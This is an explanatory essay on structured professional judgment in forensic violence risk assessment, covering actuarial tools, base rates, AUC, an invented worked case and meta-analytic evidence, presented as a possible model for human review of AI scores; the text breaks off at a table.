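# Structured professional judgment as a template for combining AI scores with human review

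## Three ways to judge risk, and how their accuracy is measured

When an automated system scores a case and a person has to act on it, an organisation must decide how to combine the score with the person's judgment. It can tell staff to follow the score or let them override it when they think it is wrong, and each choice leads to different mistakes. Forensic psychology, which serves courts, prisons and secure hospitals, has worked on this problem for decades. In its standard case, a prisoner or patient may soon be released, and a professional has to say how likely that person is to hurt someone.

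In structured professional judgment (SPJ), the assessor rates a fixed list of risk factors by written rules, then decides the final rating personally instead of using a formula. The main alternatives are actuarial tools, which turn the ratings into a risk estimate by a formula or table, and unaided judgment, in which the professional uses no instrument. Few studies connect research on these methods with the review of AI outputs. *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment* (2025), a pilot study, comes close by comparing AI models with human experts on an SPJ instrument. Applying findings about violence risk to AI review therefore relies mostly on inference.

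### What each approach fixes by rule

*Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment* (Skeem and Monahan, 2011) divides violence risk assessment into four components: choosing the risk factors, measuring them, combining the measurements, and producing the final estimate. Approaches differ in how many of these components they fix by rule.

| Approach | Choosing factors | Measuring them | Combining them | Final estimate |
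|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgment | Assessor | Assessor | Assessor | Assessor |
| Standard list of risk factors | Rule | Assessor | Assessor | Assessor |
| SPJ (example: HCR-20) | Rule | Rule | Assessor | Assessor |
| Actuarial score with professional review (COVR, LSI-R) | Rule | Rule | Rule | Assessor |
| Fully actuarial (VRAG) | Rule | Rule | Rule | Rule |

A professional who relies on unaided judgment (often called "unstructured clinical judgment" in older literature) does all four steps from experience. A published list of known risk factors helps the professional remember what to look for, but it doesn't include criteria for deciding whether a factor is present.

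On the HCR-20 (Historical-Clinical-Risk Management-20), the leading structured professional judgment (SPJ) instrument for violence, the assessor scores each of 20 items as 0 if absent, 1 if possibly present and 2 if definitely present. The assessor then weighs the items without a fixed rule and gives a summary rating, usually low, moderate or high. The HCR-20's developers saw little point in adding up the items and held that a single factor can justify a rating of high. Researchers often add them up anyway and test the total, since the same item scores can be used in a formula or a human judgment.

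The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) is at the far end of the range. Its developers wanted "the replacement of existing practice with actuarial methods", and the assessment ends once the formula produces an estimate. The Classification of Violence Risk (COVR) and the Level of Service Inventory (LSI-R) also compute an estimate, but their developers advise a professional to review it, because a factor too rare to appear on any list may matter a great deal in a particular case. Skeem and Monahan caution that clinicians may see such "rare" factors more often than they occur. If the professional replaces the formula's risk level, the change is called an override.

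Skeem and Monahan do not discuss AI review, but I infer that their scheme would put most current arrangements in the same row as the COVR. The system does every step up to and including the score, and a reviewer may then change the verdict. In SPJ, the assessor never receives a computed risk level, so there is nothing to override. Using SPJ as a template for AI review would therefore mean involving the human earlier, which is a bigger change than adding a sign-off step.

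### From items to a reoffending rate

The Static-99R is an actuarial tool for adult men who have committed sexual offences. It has ten items, and Public Safety Canada's *Static-99R Coding Rules* (2016) set the points for each. For example, a man gets 1 point each for being released at 30, never having lived with a partner for two years, having one earlier conviction for a sexual offence and having had a victim unrelated to him. If the other six items score zero, his total is 4, on a scale from −3 to 12. The evaluator then looks up that total in a table, such as the one in *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators’ Workbook* (Helmus, Lee and colleagues, 2021), where a 4 means "above average risk" and a predicted sexual reoffending rate of 9.2% over five years and 13.9% over ten. If the same man had been 60 at release, he would have lost three points for age instead of gaining one, giving him a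 total of 0 and a predicted five-year rate of 2.2%. Only the ten items count towards the score, so an evaluator who learns that the man has threatened a former victim may report the threat next to the score but may not add it in. Public Safety Canada warns that each adjustment moves the estimate further from the data behind it.

The points usually come from follow-up data. *Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide* (Rossegger, Endrass and colleagues, 2014) describes how the VRAG's developers followed 618 mentally disordered violent offenders from one Canadian hospital for an average of almost seven years after discharge. The developers chose and weighted the items by how well each separated people with higher and lower rates of reoffending. Some of the weights look perverse because they reflect who reoffended in that one sample rather than what causes violence. On the State of Tennessee's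 *Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG)* scoring form, a diagnosis of schizophrenia subtracts three points while its absence adds one, and a man whose victim died loses two points while a man whose victim was barely hurt gains two.

### How the approaches arose

The dispute over formulas is older than any of these instruments. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people paroled from Illinois prisons, with one set of forecasts from a simple count of 21 favourable and unfavourable factors and another from three prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists were slightly better at identifying who would succeed on parole but much worse at identifying who would fail, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996). They also left a sizable share of cases undecided,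 while the count gave a forecast for everyone.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 such comparisons in a book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He called a conclusion clinical if someone reached it informally, in their head, and statistical if a fixed procedure produced it from the data. After a later correction to one study, the statistical method had equalled or beaten the clinicians in every comparison. Of the 136 studies that Grove and Meehl later tallied, 64 favoured the formula, 64 came out about even and 8 favoured the clinicians. The clinicians had usually seen all the information used in the formula, and more. The studies ranged from medical diagnosis to the bankruptcy of firms, and violence was only a small part of them, so they are evidence about human judgment in general. Because nearly half were ties, they show that clinicians seldom beat the formula,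 not that they always lose to it. Grove and Meehl would still give the ties to the formula because it generally costs less.

Practice changed slowly. *Risk Assessment for Future Offending* (Heilbrun, Fairfax-Columbo and colleagues, 2017) describes a series of studies from the 1970s in which mental health professionals, using only their own judgment, were wrong about roughly two thirds of the people they expected to be violent. In the 1983 death-penalty case *Barefoot v. Estelle*, the American Psychiatric Association told the US Supreme Court that psychiatrists had no professional expertise in predicting dangerousness. The Court still allowed psychiatrists to testify about dangerousness and left juries to judge whether the testimony was reliable.

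Actuarial tools such as the VRAG were one response to this record. *Evaluation of a Model of Violence Risk Assessment Among Forensic Psychiatric Patients* (2003) lists complaints that these tools may not work outside the sample that produced them, can leave out factors that matter, hardly register change in a person, and give little help in preventing violence. SPJ appeared in the 1990s to address the problems of both actuarial tools and unaided judgment. It kept the fixed list and rating rules that unaided judgment lacked, but let assessors decide how to weigh the items. *Psychometric properties of the Spousal Assault Risk Assessment* notes that the first SPJ instrument dealt with violence against partners; the HCR-20 followed for violence in general. Actuarial and SPJ tools developed in overlapping periods, with the original Static-99 coming out in 1999, after the first SPJ instruments,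 and both kinds remain in use, although textbooks often present three "generations", each improving on the last.

The obvious objection to SPJ was already in print when the method was young. Professionals often told Grove and Meehl that they used both clinical and statistical methods, and that the two complement each other. Grove and Meehl thought this dodged the practical question, because either a formula or a person has to combine the facts about a given individual. SPJ gives this step to a person, although it is the step at which humans did worst in Meehl's evidence. Studies can test whether that choice reduces accuracy, and in recent reviews SPJ and actuarial tools are roughly equally accurate.

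### Flags, base rates and the AUC

The two-thirds figure from the 1970s means little without the base rate, which is the share of all assessed cases in which the outcome, here violence, occurs. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases in which the outcome occurs. The professionals were wrong about two thirds of the people they flagged, so their positive predictive value was about one third. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged cases in which the outcome does not occur.

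Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 people, 100 of whom will be violent. It correctly flags 70% of those 100 and wrongly flags 30% of the other 900. Now suppose the same tool, with the same two percentages, assesses 1,000 people of whom only 10 will be violent.

| | 100 violent people in 1,000 | 10 violent people in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Violent and flagged | 70 | 7 |
| Not violent but flagged | 270 | 297 |
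| All flagged | 340 | 304 |
| Positive predictive value | 21% | 2% |
| Violent and missed | 30 | 3 |
| Negative predictive value | 95% | 99.6% |

The positive predictive value is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of violent people the tool flags, and *f* is the share of non-violent people it wrongly flags. As *b* shrinks, false alarms come to outnumber correct ones.

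The tool provides some information in both columns. In the first, 21% of the flagged people turn out violent, compared with under 5% of the rest. That is a good reason to look more closely at the 340 flagged people, but a poor reason to lock them all up. How much a flag justifies also depends on the consequences of acting on it, which accuracy figures don't measure. Overall accuracy can even mislead. The tool is right about 700 people in both columns, while a rule of flagging nobody would be right about 900 in the first and 990 in the second but would miss everyone who turns out violent.

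Hassan, Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues (2022), in *Are tools that assess risk of violent radicalization fit for purpose?*, point out that violent radicalisation is so much rarer than ordinary reoffending that false positives become a central worry. A low base rate creates the same difficulty for any flag for a rare problem, including flags on AI output. If one output in a hundred has a serious fault and a checker catches 70% of the faults, at least half of its alarms will be real only if it wrongly flags no more than about 0.7% of the sound outputs.

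Researchers who compare instruments mostly report a different measure, the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of violent people correctly flagged against the share of non-violent people wrongly flagged, at each possible threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who became violent had scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The tool in the example flags only the violent person in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of such pairs and gives both people the same result in another 42%. Counting those ties as half gives an AUC of 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70.

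The example tool's AUC of 0.70 is about what real instruments achieve. Public Safety Canada gives 0.69 to 0.70 for the Static-99R and calls it moderate. The example tool's AUC is the same in both columns of the table because the AUC compares one person from each group and ignores how large the groups are. A flag can therefore be right one time in five or one time in forty-three at the same AUC.

A good AUC also doesn't mean that the printed rates are correct. Rossegger and colleagues scored the VRAG for 206 violent offenders in Zurich and followed them for seven years. The ranking held up, with an AUC of 0.72, but in five of the tool's nine risk groups the published rate was too high to fit the Swiss data, and the average error was about 21 percentage points. The Static-99R has a similar weakness, which its developers handle by printing more than one table. The man with a score of 4 has a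 five-year rate of 9.2% in the table for routine prison samples and 17.3% in the table for groups high in risk or need. *Can evaluators be confident in the relative risk differences* (Lee and Hanson, 2021) pooled 12 routine samples with 7,224 people. Even among these samples, the base rates varied more than chance would explain, while the rise in risk from one score to the next stayed steady. For violence risk, a tool's ranking of people seems to hold up better in new samples than the percentages attached to it. An AI score might behave the same way on a new stream of cases, but that is a guess until someone checks it there.

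Some critics go further and doubt that anyone can learn much about an individual from a group's rate. Hart, Michie and Cooke argued in 2007 that the margins of error around a single person's estimate are so wide that the estimate is "virtually meaningless". Hanson and Howard replied in 2010 that the margins are wide because the outcome has only two values, violent or not violent, and that the objection would apply equally to any method that estimates a likelihood, including SPJ. Skeem and Monahan, who report the exchange, agree with the reply. They borrow a thought experiment from Grove and Meehl, in which a prisoner must play Russian roulette once and may choose a revolver with one live round or one with five. The prisoner has every reason to prefer the first, even though they will play only once. Skeem and Monahan concede that nobody knows the probability of violence as surely as the number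 of rounds in a revolver.

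## How a structured professional judgment assessment is carried out

The HCR-20 has no table for converting item ratings into a risk level. Version 2 (1997) left that step mostly to the assessor's discretion. Version 3 (2013) divides the assessment into seven steps: gathering information, rating the presence of risk factors, rating their relevance, formulation, scenario planning, management and final ratings (Challinor, Ogundalu and colleagues, 2021, *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20*). Version 3 applies to adults in prisons, forensic services and general psychiatry, according to Simon Fraser University's *HCR-20 (Version 3)*.

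An invented case shows how the steps connect. Daniel is 34, has schizophrenia and has spent three years in a secure hospital for stabbing a neighbour. Five years before the stabbing, he broke another neighbour's jaw. The hospital has to decide whether he can move to a flat in the community.

### Gathering information

The assessor collects evidence about the person's past violence, present state and likely future circumstances, usually from case files, interviews and staff who know the person. The files matter because people's explanations of their own violence may contradict the records. Daniel says that both attacks were about noise. According to the police statements, he shouted both times that the neighbour was pumping gas into his flat. An assessor who relied on the interview would attribute the attacks to a bad temper and carry that mistake through every later step.

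The HCR-20's developers recommend involving several disciplines, partly so that the assessment misses less information, although they don't claim that a team predicts violence better. *Evaluation of a modified procedure for rating the presence of HCR-20 V3* (Minoudis, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found, however, that one clinician usually completed the assessment at the eight British prison and hospital sites studied, often after consulting colleagues.

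### Rating which factors are present

The assessor next rates 20 items. Ten historical items cover problems at any time in the person's life, five clinical items cover recent problems, and five risk management items cover problems the assessor expects. In *Predicting violence in female forensic inpatients with substance use disorders*, the clinical items cover the previous six months and the risk management items cover the next six. *Rating Sheet for Version 3 of the HCR-20* (Douglas, Hart and colleagues, 2013) has four boxes for each item: N if the factor is absent, P if it is possibly or partly present, Y if it is present, and Omit. The assessor also marks whether the risk management items describe life inside or outside an institution. Daniel's living situation gets a Y because the flat on offer shares thin walls with two neighbours. If he were staying in hospital, it might get an N.

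Each group of items ends with a line for "other considerations", where the assessor can add a factor that matters in this case but isn't on the list.

The table compares Daniel with Owen, an invented 41-year-old prisoner who has a long record of pub fights and is due for release. The letter shows whether the factor is present. The word after it is the relevance rating, which the assessor adds in the next step. Absent factors get no relevance rating in this example.

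| Item | Daniel | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| H1 Violence | Y, high | Y, moderate |
| H2 Other antisocial behaviour | N | Y, low |
| H3 Relationships | P, low | Y, low |
| H4 Employment | Y, low | Y, high |
| H5 Substance use | N | Y, high |
| H6 Major mental disorder | Y, high | N |
| H7 Personality disorder | N | P, low |
| H8 Traumatic experiences | N | Y, moderate |
| H9 Violent attitudes | N | P, low |
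| H10 Treatment or supervision response (past) | Y, high | Y, moderate |
| C1 Insight | Y, high | P, low |
| C2 Violent ideation or intent | N | N |
| C3 Symptoms of major mental disorder | P, high | N |
| C4 Instability | N | P, low |
| C5 Treatment or supervision response (recent) | P, high | N |
| R1 Professional services and plans | Y, high | N |
| R2 Living situation | Y, high | P, moderate |
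| R3 Personal support | P, moderate | P, low |
| R4 Treatment or supervision response (future) | Y, high | N |
| R5 Stress or coping | P, moderate | P, moderate |
| Total, if someone adds it up (N = 0, P = 1, Y = 2) | 21 | 21 |

Some items combine several questions. A longer version of the sheet, available from PsychDB, splits the insight item into awareness of the mental disorder, of the risk of violence and of the need for treatment. Daniel agrees that he was ill and that he hurt people, but he thinks he is cured and wants to stop his medication. The assessor has to give the whole item one letter and chooses Y because Daniel's attitude to treatment matters most for his safety.

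The three-level scale is also coarse. Among the 225 men in the study by Minoudis and colleagues, the average rating for past violence was 1.95 out of 2, so the item barely distinguished between them. The team, which included two of the HCR-20's authors, also had clinicians rate every item on a seven-point scale. These finer ratings predicted violence about as well as the usual ones. They might still register small improvements that leave a patient at P on the three-point scale, but the team did not test that.

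Under the HCR-20's instructions, assessors should not add up the ratings, but some services do. *Discriminative and predictive validity of risk assessment measures for women incarcerated* (Papalia, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) describes how the prison service in Victoria, Australia, has clinicians rate the historical items from the file and give the full assessment only to women who score at least 8 out of 20. By that rule, Daniel would narrowly qualify with 9 historical points, and Owen would qualify easily with 16. The researchers also found that some of the totals on file contained addition errors.

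### When information is missing

Daniel will not talk about his childhood, and his file contains nothing about it. The assessor at first marks traumatic experiences as Omit, because an N would mean he had none. Two weeks later his sister describes an uneventful childhood, and the assessor changes the rating to N. Gaps like this are common. In 37 of the 225 cases that Minoudis and colleagues collected, clinicians left at least one item unrated because they lacked the case history they needed.

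Researchers who want a total have to account for missing ratings. Papalia and colleagues scaled up the total from the items that had ratings. Without the sister's account, Daniel's 21 points would come from 19 items and scale up to 22.1. Scaling up treats the unknown factor as similar to the known ones, whereas adding up only the available ratings treats it as absent.

Laake, Roaldset and colleagues (2026), in *"Don't know" scores should be considered when assessing violence risk for youth*, tested whether a "don't know" answer about a risk factor indicates as low a risk of violence as an answer that the factor is absent. They used the V-RISK-Y, a 12-item checklist that staff fill in when someone aged 12 to 18 arrives at an acute institution. Staff can answer "don't know" when they have too little information or when the information conflicts, according to *Validation of a violence risk screening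 for youth in psychiatric inpatient care*. The sample was 517 young people in four psychiatric units and four residential care institutions, 59 of whom were violent or made threats during their stay. The share of "don't know" answers ranged from 15.5% for suspicion to 43.3% for severe trauma.

On 11 of the 12 items, violence was more common after "don't know" than after "no". For lack of empathy, the rates were 17.4% and 6.5%, so the odds of violence were about three times as high after "don't know". When the researchers adjusted for sex and type of institution, the odds were 2.1 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.07 to 4.12. For eight other items, the odds were still higher after "don't know", but not significantly so, and one significant result in 12 tests could easily be chance. The study is a good reason not to record "don't know" as "no", but it is weaker evidence that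 missing information is itself a warning sign.

A form for reviewing AI outputs could include a similar box, because a reviewer who can only choose between "fault" and "no fault" has to record a point they did not check as one or the other. This suggestion is an inference from violence risk assessment, since the study did not involve AI.

### Rating relevance

A factor can be present without having much to do with the person's violence. Minoudis and colleagues call a factor relevant if the assessor thinks it helps cause the person's violence or makes the risk harder to manage. The assessor rates each factor's relevance as low, moderate or high.

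Both men have a Y for employment. Daniel has never kept a job for more than a few months, but he was also out of work during the years when he hurt nobody. Neither of his attacks had anything to do with work or money, so his assessor rates the item's relevance as low. Owen started drinking heavily each time he lost a job, and his fights followed. His assessor rates the item's relevance as high.

The list of items cannot settle these claims about causes. *Identifying Causal Risk Factors for Violence among Discharged Patients* (Coid, Kallis and colleagues, 2015) points out that researchers standardised SPJ instruments with statistical models that predict violence rather than models of what causes it. The list is therefore a good reason to ask Daniel about work, but the answer has to come from his own history. That history contains only two attacks, so an assessor can easily see a pattern that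 may not be real.

Relevance ratings may not improve prediction either. Brookstein, Daffern and colleagues used records to follow 100 forensic patients for up to about 13 years after they left an Australian hospital. The presence ratings predicted violent reoffending, but adding the relevance ratings did not improve the prediction. The relevance ratings could still help staff decide what to treat.

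### Formulation

The assessor now has to explain how the relevant factors work together by writing a formulation, a short causal account of why and how this person might be violent. Hart and Logan's (2011) chapter, *Formulation of Violence Risk Using Evidence-Based Assessments*, sets out a way of writing one. Stephen Hart also helped develop the HCR-20.

Hart and Logan treat violence as a decision, though often a hasty or badly informed one. Before acting, the person considers violence, expects some benefit from it, accepts the costs and judges it feasible. Risk factors can affect this decision in three ways. Motivators increase the benefits the person expects, disinhibitors reduce the costs the person sees, and destabilisers disrupt the person's ability to monitor and control decisions.

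Daniel's assessor writes that Daniel stops his medication when he feels well, because he doesn't believe he still needs it. Within a few months he becomes convinced that a neighbour is trying to kill him. The delusion motivates him to attack the neighbour, because he sees the attack as self-defence. It also disinhibits him, since prison seems better than being killed. His disordered thinking makes it harder for him to question the belief. The assessor does not mention unemployment in the account.

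A convincing story can be wrong, so one safeguard is to write a rival account and look for evidence that separates the two. In Daniel's case, the rival account might be the one he gives himself, that he attacks people because he can't stand noise. The evidence counts against this, because he lived above a noisy bar for two years while taking his medication and never threatened anyone.

Sometimes the evidence supports more than one explanation of a person's violence. Hart and Logan describe a real but disguised case of a 37-year-old man convicted of attacking two sex workers. The evaluator wrote two formulations. In one, the man used violence to regain a sense of mastery when he felt angry or insecure about women. In the other, he was at least partly acting out violent sexual fantasies. The evaluator kept both and recommended further assessment of the man's sexual interests alongside treatment.

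### Scenarios

A formulation mostly explains the past. To apply it to the future, the assessor describes several scenarios in which the person might plausibly become violent. Hart and Logan suggest starting with a repeat of the most recent violence, then imagining a milder outcome, a worse one and a "twist" in which the victim or the type of violence changes. The assessor drops any scenarios that do not fit the facts. Three to five are usually enough. For each one, the assessor considers the kind of violence, its severity, how soon and how often it might happen, and how likely it is.

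Daniel's assessor writes four scenarios:

- **Repeat:** Daniel stops his medication after the move, starts taping over the air vents, and stabs a neighbour about four months later.
- **Milder:** The suspicions return and he shouts at a neighbour through the door, but staff notice and restart his treatment.
- **Worse:** He hides his symptoms, buys a larger knife and kills someone.
- **Twist:** He decides that the nurse who brings his medication is poisoning him, and attacks her.

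Hart and Logan argue that a probability alone leaves out most of what a clinician needs. A 10% chance of violence could mean that a deluded man may kill his family with an axe within a week, or do something much less serious at some point in ten years. The man in their real case scored 3 on the original Static-99, which corresponded to a 12% rate of sexual reoffending over five years. That number didn't show whom he might attack or what could set him off. They acknowledge that other researchers think a prediction is enough for some decisions.

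Scenarios depend on the assessor's imagination, and an assessor who has never seen a patient attack a nurse may not think of that possibility. Guidance is also limited in places. According to *The Role of Situational Factors in Child-to-Parent Abuse*, clinicians have to consider the circumstances of violent events when they write formulations and scenarios, but are told little about what those circumstances are or how they affect risk.

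### The management plan

The plan should make each scenario less likely or less harmful. Hart and Logan divide the measures into monitoring, treatment, supervision and safety planning for possible victims. For Daniel, the assessor recommends a long-acting injection, because he could stop taking tablets without anyone noticing. A nurse will visit every week and check for taped vents and complaints about gas. His discharge conditions will let the hospital recall him if he refuses treatment. The assessor also asks for a flat without shared walls, and for staff to visit in pairs if his suspicions return.

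The relevance ratings affect what goes into the plan. A job scheme might be good for Daniel, but the assessor would not count on it to prevent violence. For Owen, help with finding work belongs near the top of the plan, next to alcohol treatment.

A sensible plan can still fail if nobody carries it out. No community team has yet agreed to take Daniel, so the assessor rated professional services and plans Y. Weak scenarios also lead to a weak plan. If the assessor had not considered that Daniel might attack the nurse, the plan might have sent the nurse to see him alone.

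### Summary ratings

The assessor finishes by rating three risks as low, moderate or high: future violence (also called "case prioritisation"), serious physical harm and imminent violence. The form also has a space for the date of the next assessment.

A rating describes both how likely violence is and how much work the case needs. In a real case described by Hart and Logan, "moderate" meant that preventing further sexual violence would take more effort than average. *Evaluation of a Model of Violence Risk Assessment Among Forensic Psychiatric Patients* explains that final ratings also reflect how relevant the risk factors are, how they interact, and how well monitoring, treatment and supervision are likely to work. Two people with the same total score can therefore get different ratings.

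The assessor rates Daniel high for future violence. Most of his highly relevant factors form one chain, from stopping medication to delusions to an attack. He wants to stop his medication, and no team is in place to notice if he does. His rating for serious physical harm is also high because he has already used a knife. His rating for imminent violence is low while hospital staff supervise his medication. The assessor will reassess him before he moves and again three months later, or sooner if he misses an injection.

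Owen has the same total but gets moderate for future violence and low for the other two ratings. Sixteen of his 21 points come from factors in his history, several of which have little to do with his fights. He fights when he drinks, and staff can check whether he has been drinking with a breath test. He has attended every session of an alcohol programme, and a service outside prison has already booked his first appointment. His fights have left people with bruises but no serious injuries.

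Combining likelihood with the effort required makes the rating useful for planning but harder to check later. If Daniel's team follows the plan and he harms nobody, the high rating may have been a mistake, or it may have led to the help that prevented an attack. Researchers have also seldom tested the HCR-20 ratings in their intended form. Challinor and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of Version 3 and found only one that used all three ratings.

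### Other SPJ instruments

Other SPJ instruments keep the fixed items and the final judgment but change what the assessor rates. The Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth (SAVRY) is for adolescents, so it includes items on friends, school and parents, along with a short list of protective factors. The Short-Term Assessment of Risk and Treatability (START) covers several short-term risks, including self-harm, and staff rate each of its 20 items as both a strength and a vulnerability. Rating everything twice may add little. *Susceptibility (risk and protective) factors for in-patient violence and self-harm* (Abidin, Davoren and colleagues, 2013) reports a correlation of −0.947 between the strength and vulnerability scores of 98 patients in an Irish secure hospital, which means that patients who scored high on one nearly always scored low on the other, although the same researcher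 made both sets of ratings. The Spousal Assault Risk Assessment (SARA) covers violence against partners, and its current version also considers what makes the victim vulnerable. The Structured Assessment of Protective Factors (SAPROF) contains only factors that may reduce risk. *Perceptions of procedural justice and coercion among forensic psychiatric patients* lists 17 of them, including self-control, motivation for treatment and social network, which the assessor uses to reach an overall judgment of protection. The Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18) is for possible lone attackers. It combines eight warning behaviours, such as telling someone else about a planned attack, with ten longer-standing characteristics, such as a personal grievance.

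### How much structure the final judgment has

Critics of SPJ object that it defines how to rate the items much more strictly than how to combine them. Acklin and Velasquez (2021), in *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, trace this criticism to Hilton and colleagues and to Falzer. Daniel's assessor has no rule for weighing Daniel's wish to stop medication against his good behaviour on the ward, so a second assessor could agree with every item rating and still reach a different conclusion.

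Raters can also reach the same conclusion through different reasoning. In 2019, Cheng, Haag and Olver had four people use the HCR-20 Version 3 to rate 32 patients in a Canadian forensic hospital from archived records. The raters agreed closely on the summary ratings, but the items linked to those ratings differed from one rater to another, and each rater had different biases. These differences matter because the factors behind a rating are supposed to become targets for treatment. However, with 20 items and only 32 patients, a statistical model cannot reliably identify which items influenced a rating, so some of the apparent differences may be noise.

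Defenders of SPJ reply that the formulation and scenarios provide the missing structure. Daniel's assessor has to explain how stopping medication could lead Daniel to attack a neighbour, not just write "high". A colleague can then check that explanation against the police statements and the dates of Daniel's prescriptions, whereas a total score of 21 comes with no comparable explanation to check.

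The reply answers part of the objection. Formulation and scenarios make the reasons visible, but they do not determine how much each reason should count, and no rule turns four scenarios into a rating of high rather than moderate. There is also very little evidence that these steps improve the final judgment. Of the 21 Version 3 studies in the review by Challinor and colleagues, 18 examined the presence ratings, one examined formulation, and none examined scenarios or management plans. Researchers have done much more work on the separate question of whether the final rating predicts violence better than the total.

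Acklin and Velasquez would make the step more formal without using a formula. They propose an SPJ procedure for deciding whether a defendant was criminally responsible, in which the evaluator tests the conclusion using Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The evaluator lists the possible explanations and checks which evidence contradicts each one, much as Daniel's assessor did with the noise. They demonstrate the procedure on a single homicide case, which shows that an evaluator can carry it out but not that it leads to better decisions.

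## How well structured judgment predicts violence, compared with unaided judgment and actuarial tools

Researchers usually test an instrument by collecting ratings and later checking who became violent. Instruments predict violence better than unaided judgment does, although the older evidence for this was weaker than commonly believed. SPJ instruments and actuarial tools predict about equally well, but the studies could easily have missed a modest difference between them.

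### Instruments against unaided judgment

The best evidence comes from a meta-analysis by Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*. It pooled 31 studies, all of which compared an instrument directly with unaided judgment, and covered 169 effect sizes and 45,673 risk judgments. The team registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. Total scores on the instruments predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unaided judgment did. The advantage remained when the team allowed for weaknesses in the studies, and it held across populations, settings and ways of measuring the outcome.

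These were total scores, not summary ratings. Daniel and Owen, the two invented men with 21 points each, would count as equally risky in such a study, although their assessors rated them differently. The result is therefore good evidence for a fixed list with rating rules, but it doesn't show that an SPJ assessor's final rating is more accurate than the same professional's unaided judgment.

Supporters of violence risk instruments used to rely on two older meta-analyses. Grove and colleagues (2000) found statistical predictions about 10% more accurate than clinical ones. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) put the advantage at 13% overall and 17% for violence or crime, according to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*. Neither provides much evidence about these instruments. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021)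 point out in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending Better than Unstructured Judgment?* that each included ten or fewer studies of offending, and that those studies tested statistical models made for research, not instruments that clinicians use. Ægisdóttir and colleagues had only four such studies and called the overall advantage of statistical methods "not overwhelming".

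The 2021 review also converted the results of four other meta-analyses into AUCs. Mossman (1994) and Bonta, Law and Hanson (1998) tested statistical models, while Guy (2008) and Hanson and Morton-Bourgon (2009) tested instruments in use.

| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Unaided judgment | SPJ instruments | Statistical models or actuarial tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mossman | Violence | 0.67 | – | 0.71 |
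| Bonta and colleagues | Violence | 0.55 | – | 0.65 |
| Guy | Any offending | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Hanson and Morton-Bourgon | Violence | 0.56 | – | 0.71 |
| Hanson and Morton-Bourgon | Sexual offending | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

Unaided judgment did better than guessing in every row, though often not by much. For sexual offending, in the last row, SPJ instruments hardly improved on unaided judgment, but the SPJ figure comes from only six studies. The numbers within each row also come from different sets of studies, so some of the gaps may be due to differences in the people assessed or the length of follow-up.

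The studies these reviews drew on had worse problems. Viljoen and colleagues (2021) examined 46 of them, about two thirds from the 1980s or earlier, and rated 89% at high risk of bias. In 41% of the studies, the researchers had no risk judgment to test and inferred one from a legal decision, such as whether to release someone. But a judge may release a man because the jail is full, even if the judge thinks he is dangerous.

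The comparison was often unfair to clinicians as well. Most of the unaided judgments came from real practice, while researchers made all of the structured ratings for their studies. Suppose a clinician correctly judges that a patient is dangerous and arranges treatment that works. The patient then harms nobody, so the study counts the clinician's warning as a false alarm. A researcher's rating doesn't change anyone's treatment, so it can't cause this error. Some of the statistical models also had an unfair advantage because researchers tested them on the same people whose data they had used to build them. In Mossman's meta-analysis, such models had an average AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.71 for models tested on new people.

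In 2018, Dressel and Farid gave people recruited online short descriptions of real defendants and asked them who would reoffend. The participants were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in American courts. But they learned after each of their 50 predictions whether they were right, and clinicians rarely get such feedback. When Lin and colleagues (2020) removed the feedback, risk tools did significantly better than people. These experiments suggest a reason to tell people who review AI outputs which of their past verdicts were wrong, though the participants were not reviewing AI outputs.

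Nobody has properly tested why instruments do better. Viljoen and colleagues (2021) suggest that they may direct attention to the right facts, give those facts better weights, or stop a first impression from dominating the assessment. If most of the benefit comes from asking the right questions, a good list may be enough for anyone who wants to borrow from SPJ. If it comes from the weights, SPJ may lose some of it in the final step, where the assessor decides how much each item counts.

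### SPJ instruments against actuarial tools

*A comparative study of violence risk assessment tools* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2011) examined nine common instruments, some actuarial and some based on structured judgment, in 68 studies with 25,980 people. According to Palo Alto University's summary, the two approaches predicted violence about equally well, and instruments designed for a particular group or outcome did better than general ones.

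The next year, *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) pooled 73 samples with about 24,800 people from 13 countries. It again found no evidence that accuracy depended on whether an instrument was actuarial or SPJ, but the two reviews share many samples, so this is not independent confirmation. The four violence instruments, which were the VRAG and three SPJ instruments (the HCR-20, SARA and SAVRY), had a median AUC of 0.72. The SAVRY may have done better than the rest, but it is for adolescents, so its lead could reflect the people assessed rather than the SPJ method.

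For SPJ instruments, the team asked the original researchers how many people were in the low, moderate and high risk groups. A comparison based on these groups is more relevant to the assessor's judgment than one based on total scores.

Fazel and colleagues counted people as flagged if an instrument rated them moderate or high risk. By that standard, the violence instruments flagged 92% of the people who became violent, but also 64% of those who did not. The median base rate of violence in the samples was about 32%.

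| | Will be violent | Will not be violent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or high risk | 294 | 435 | 729 |
| Low risk | 26 | 245 | 271 |
| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

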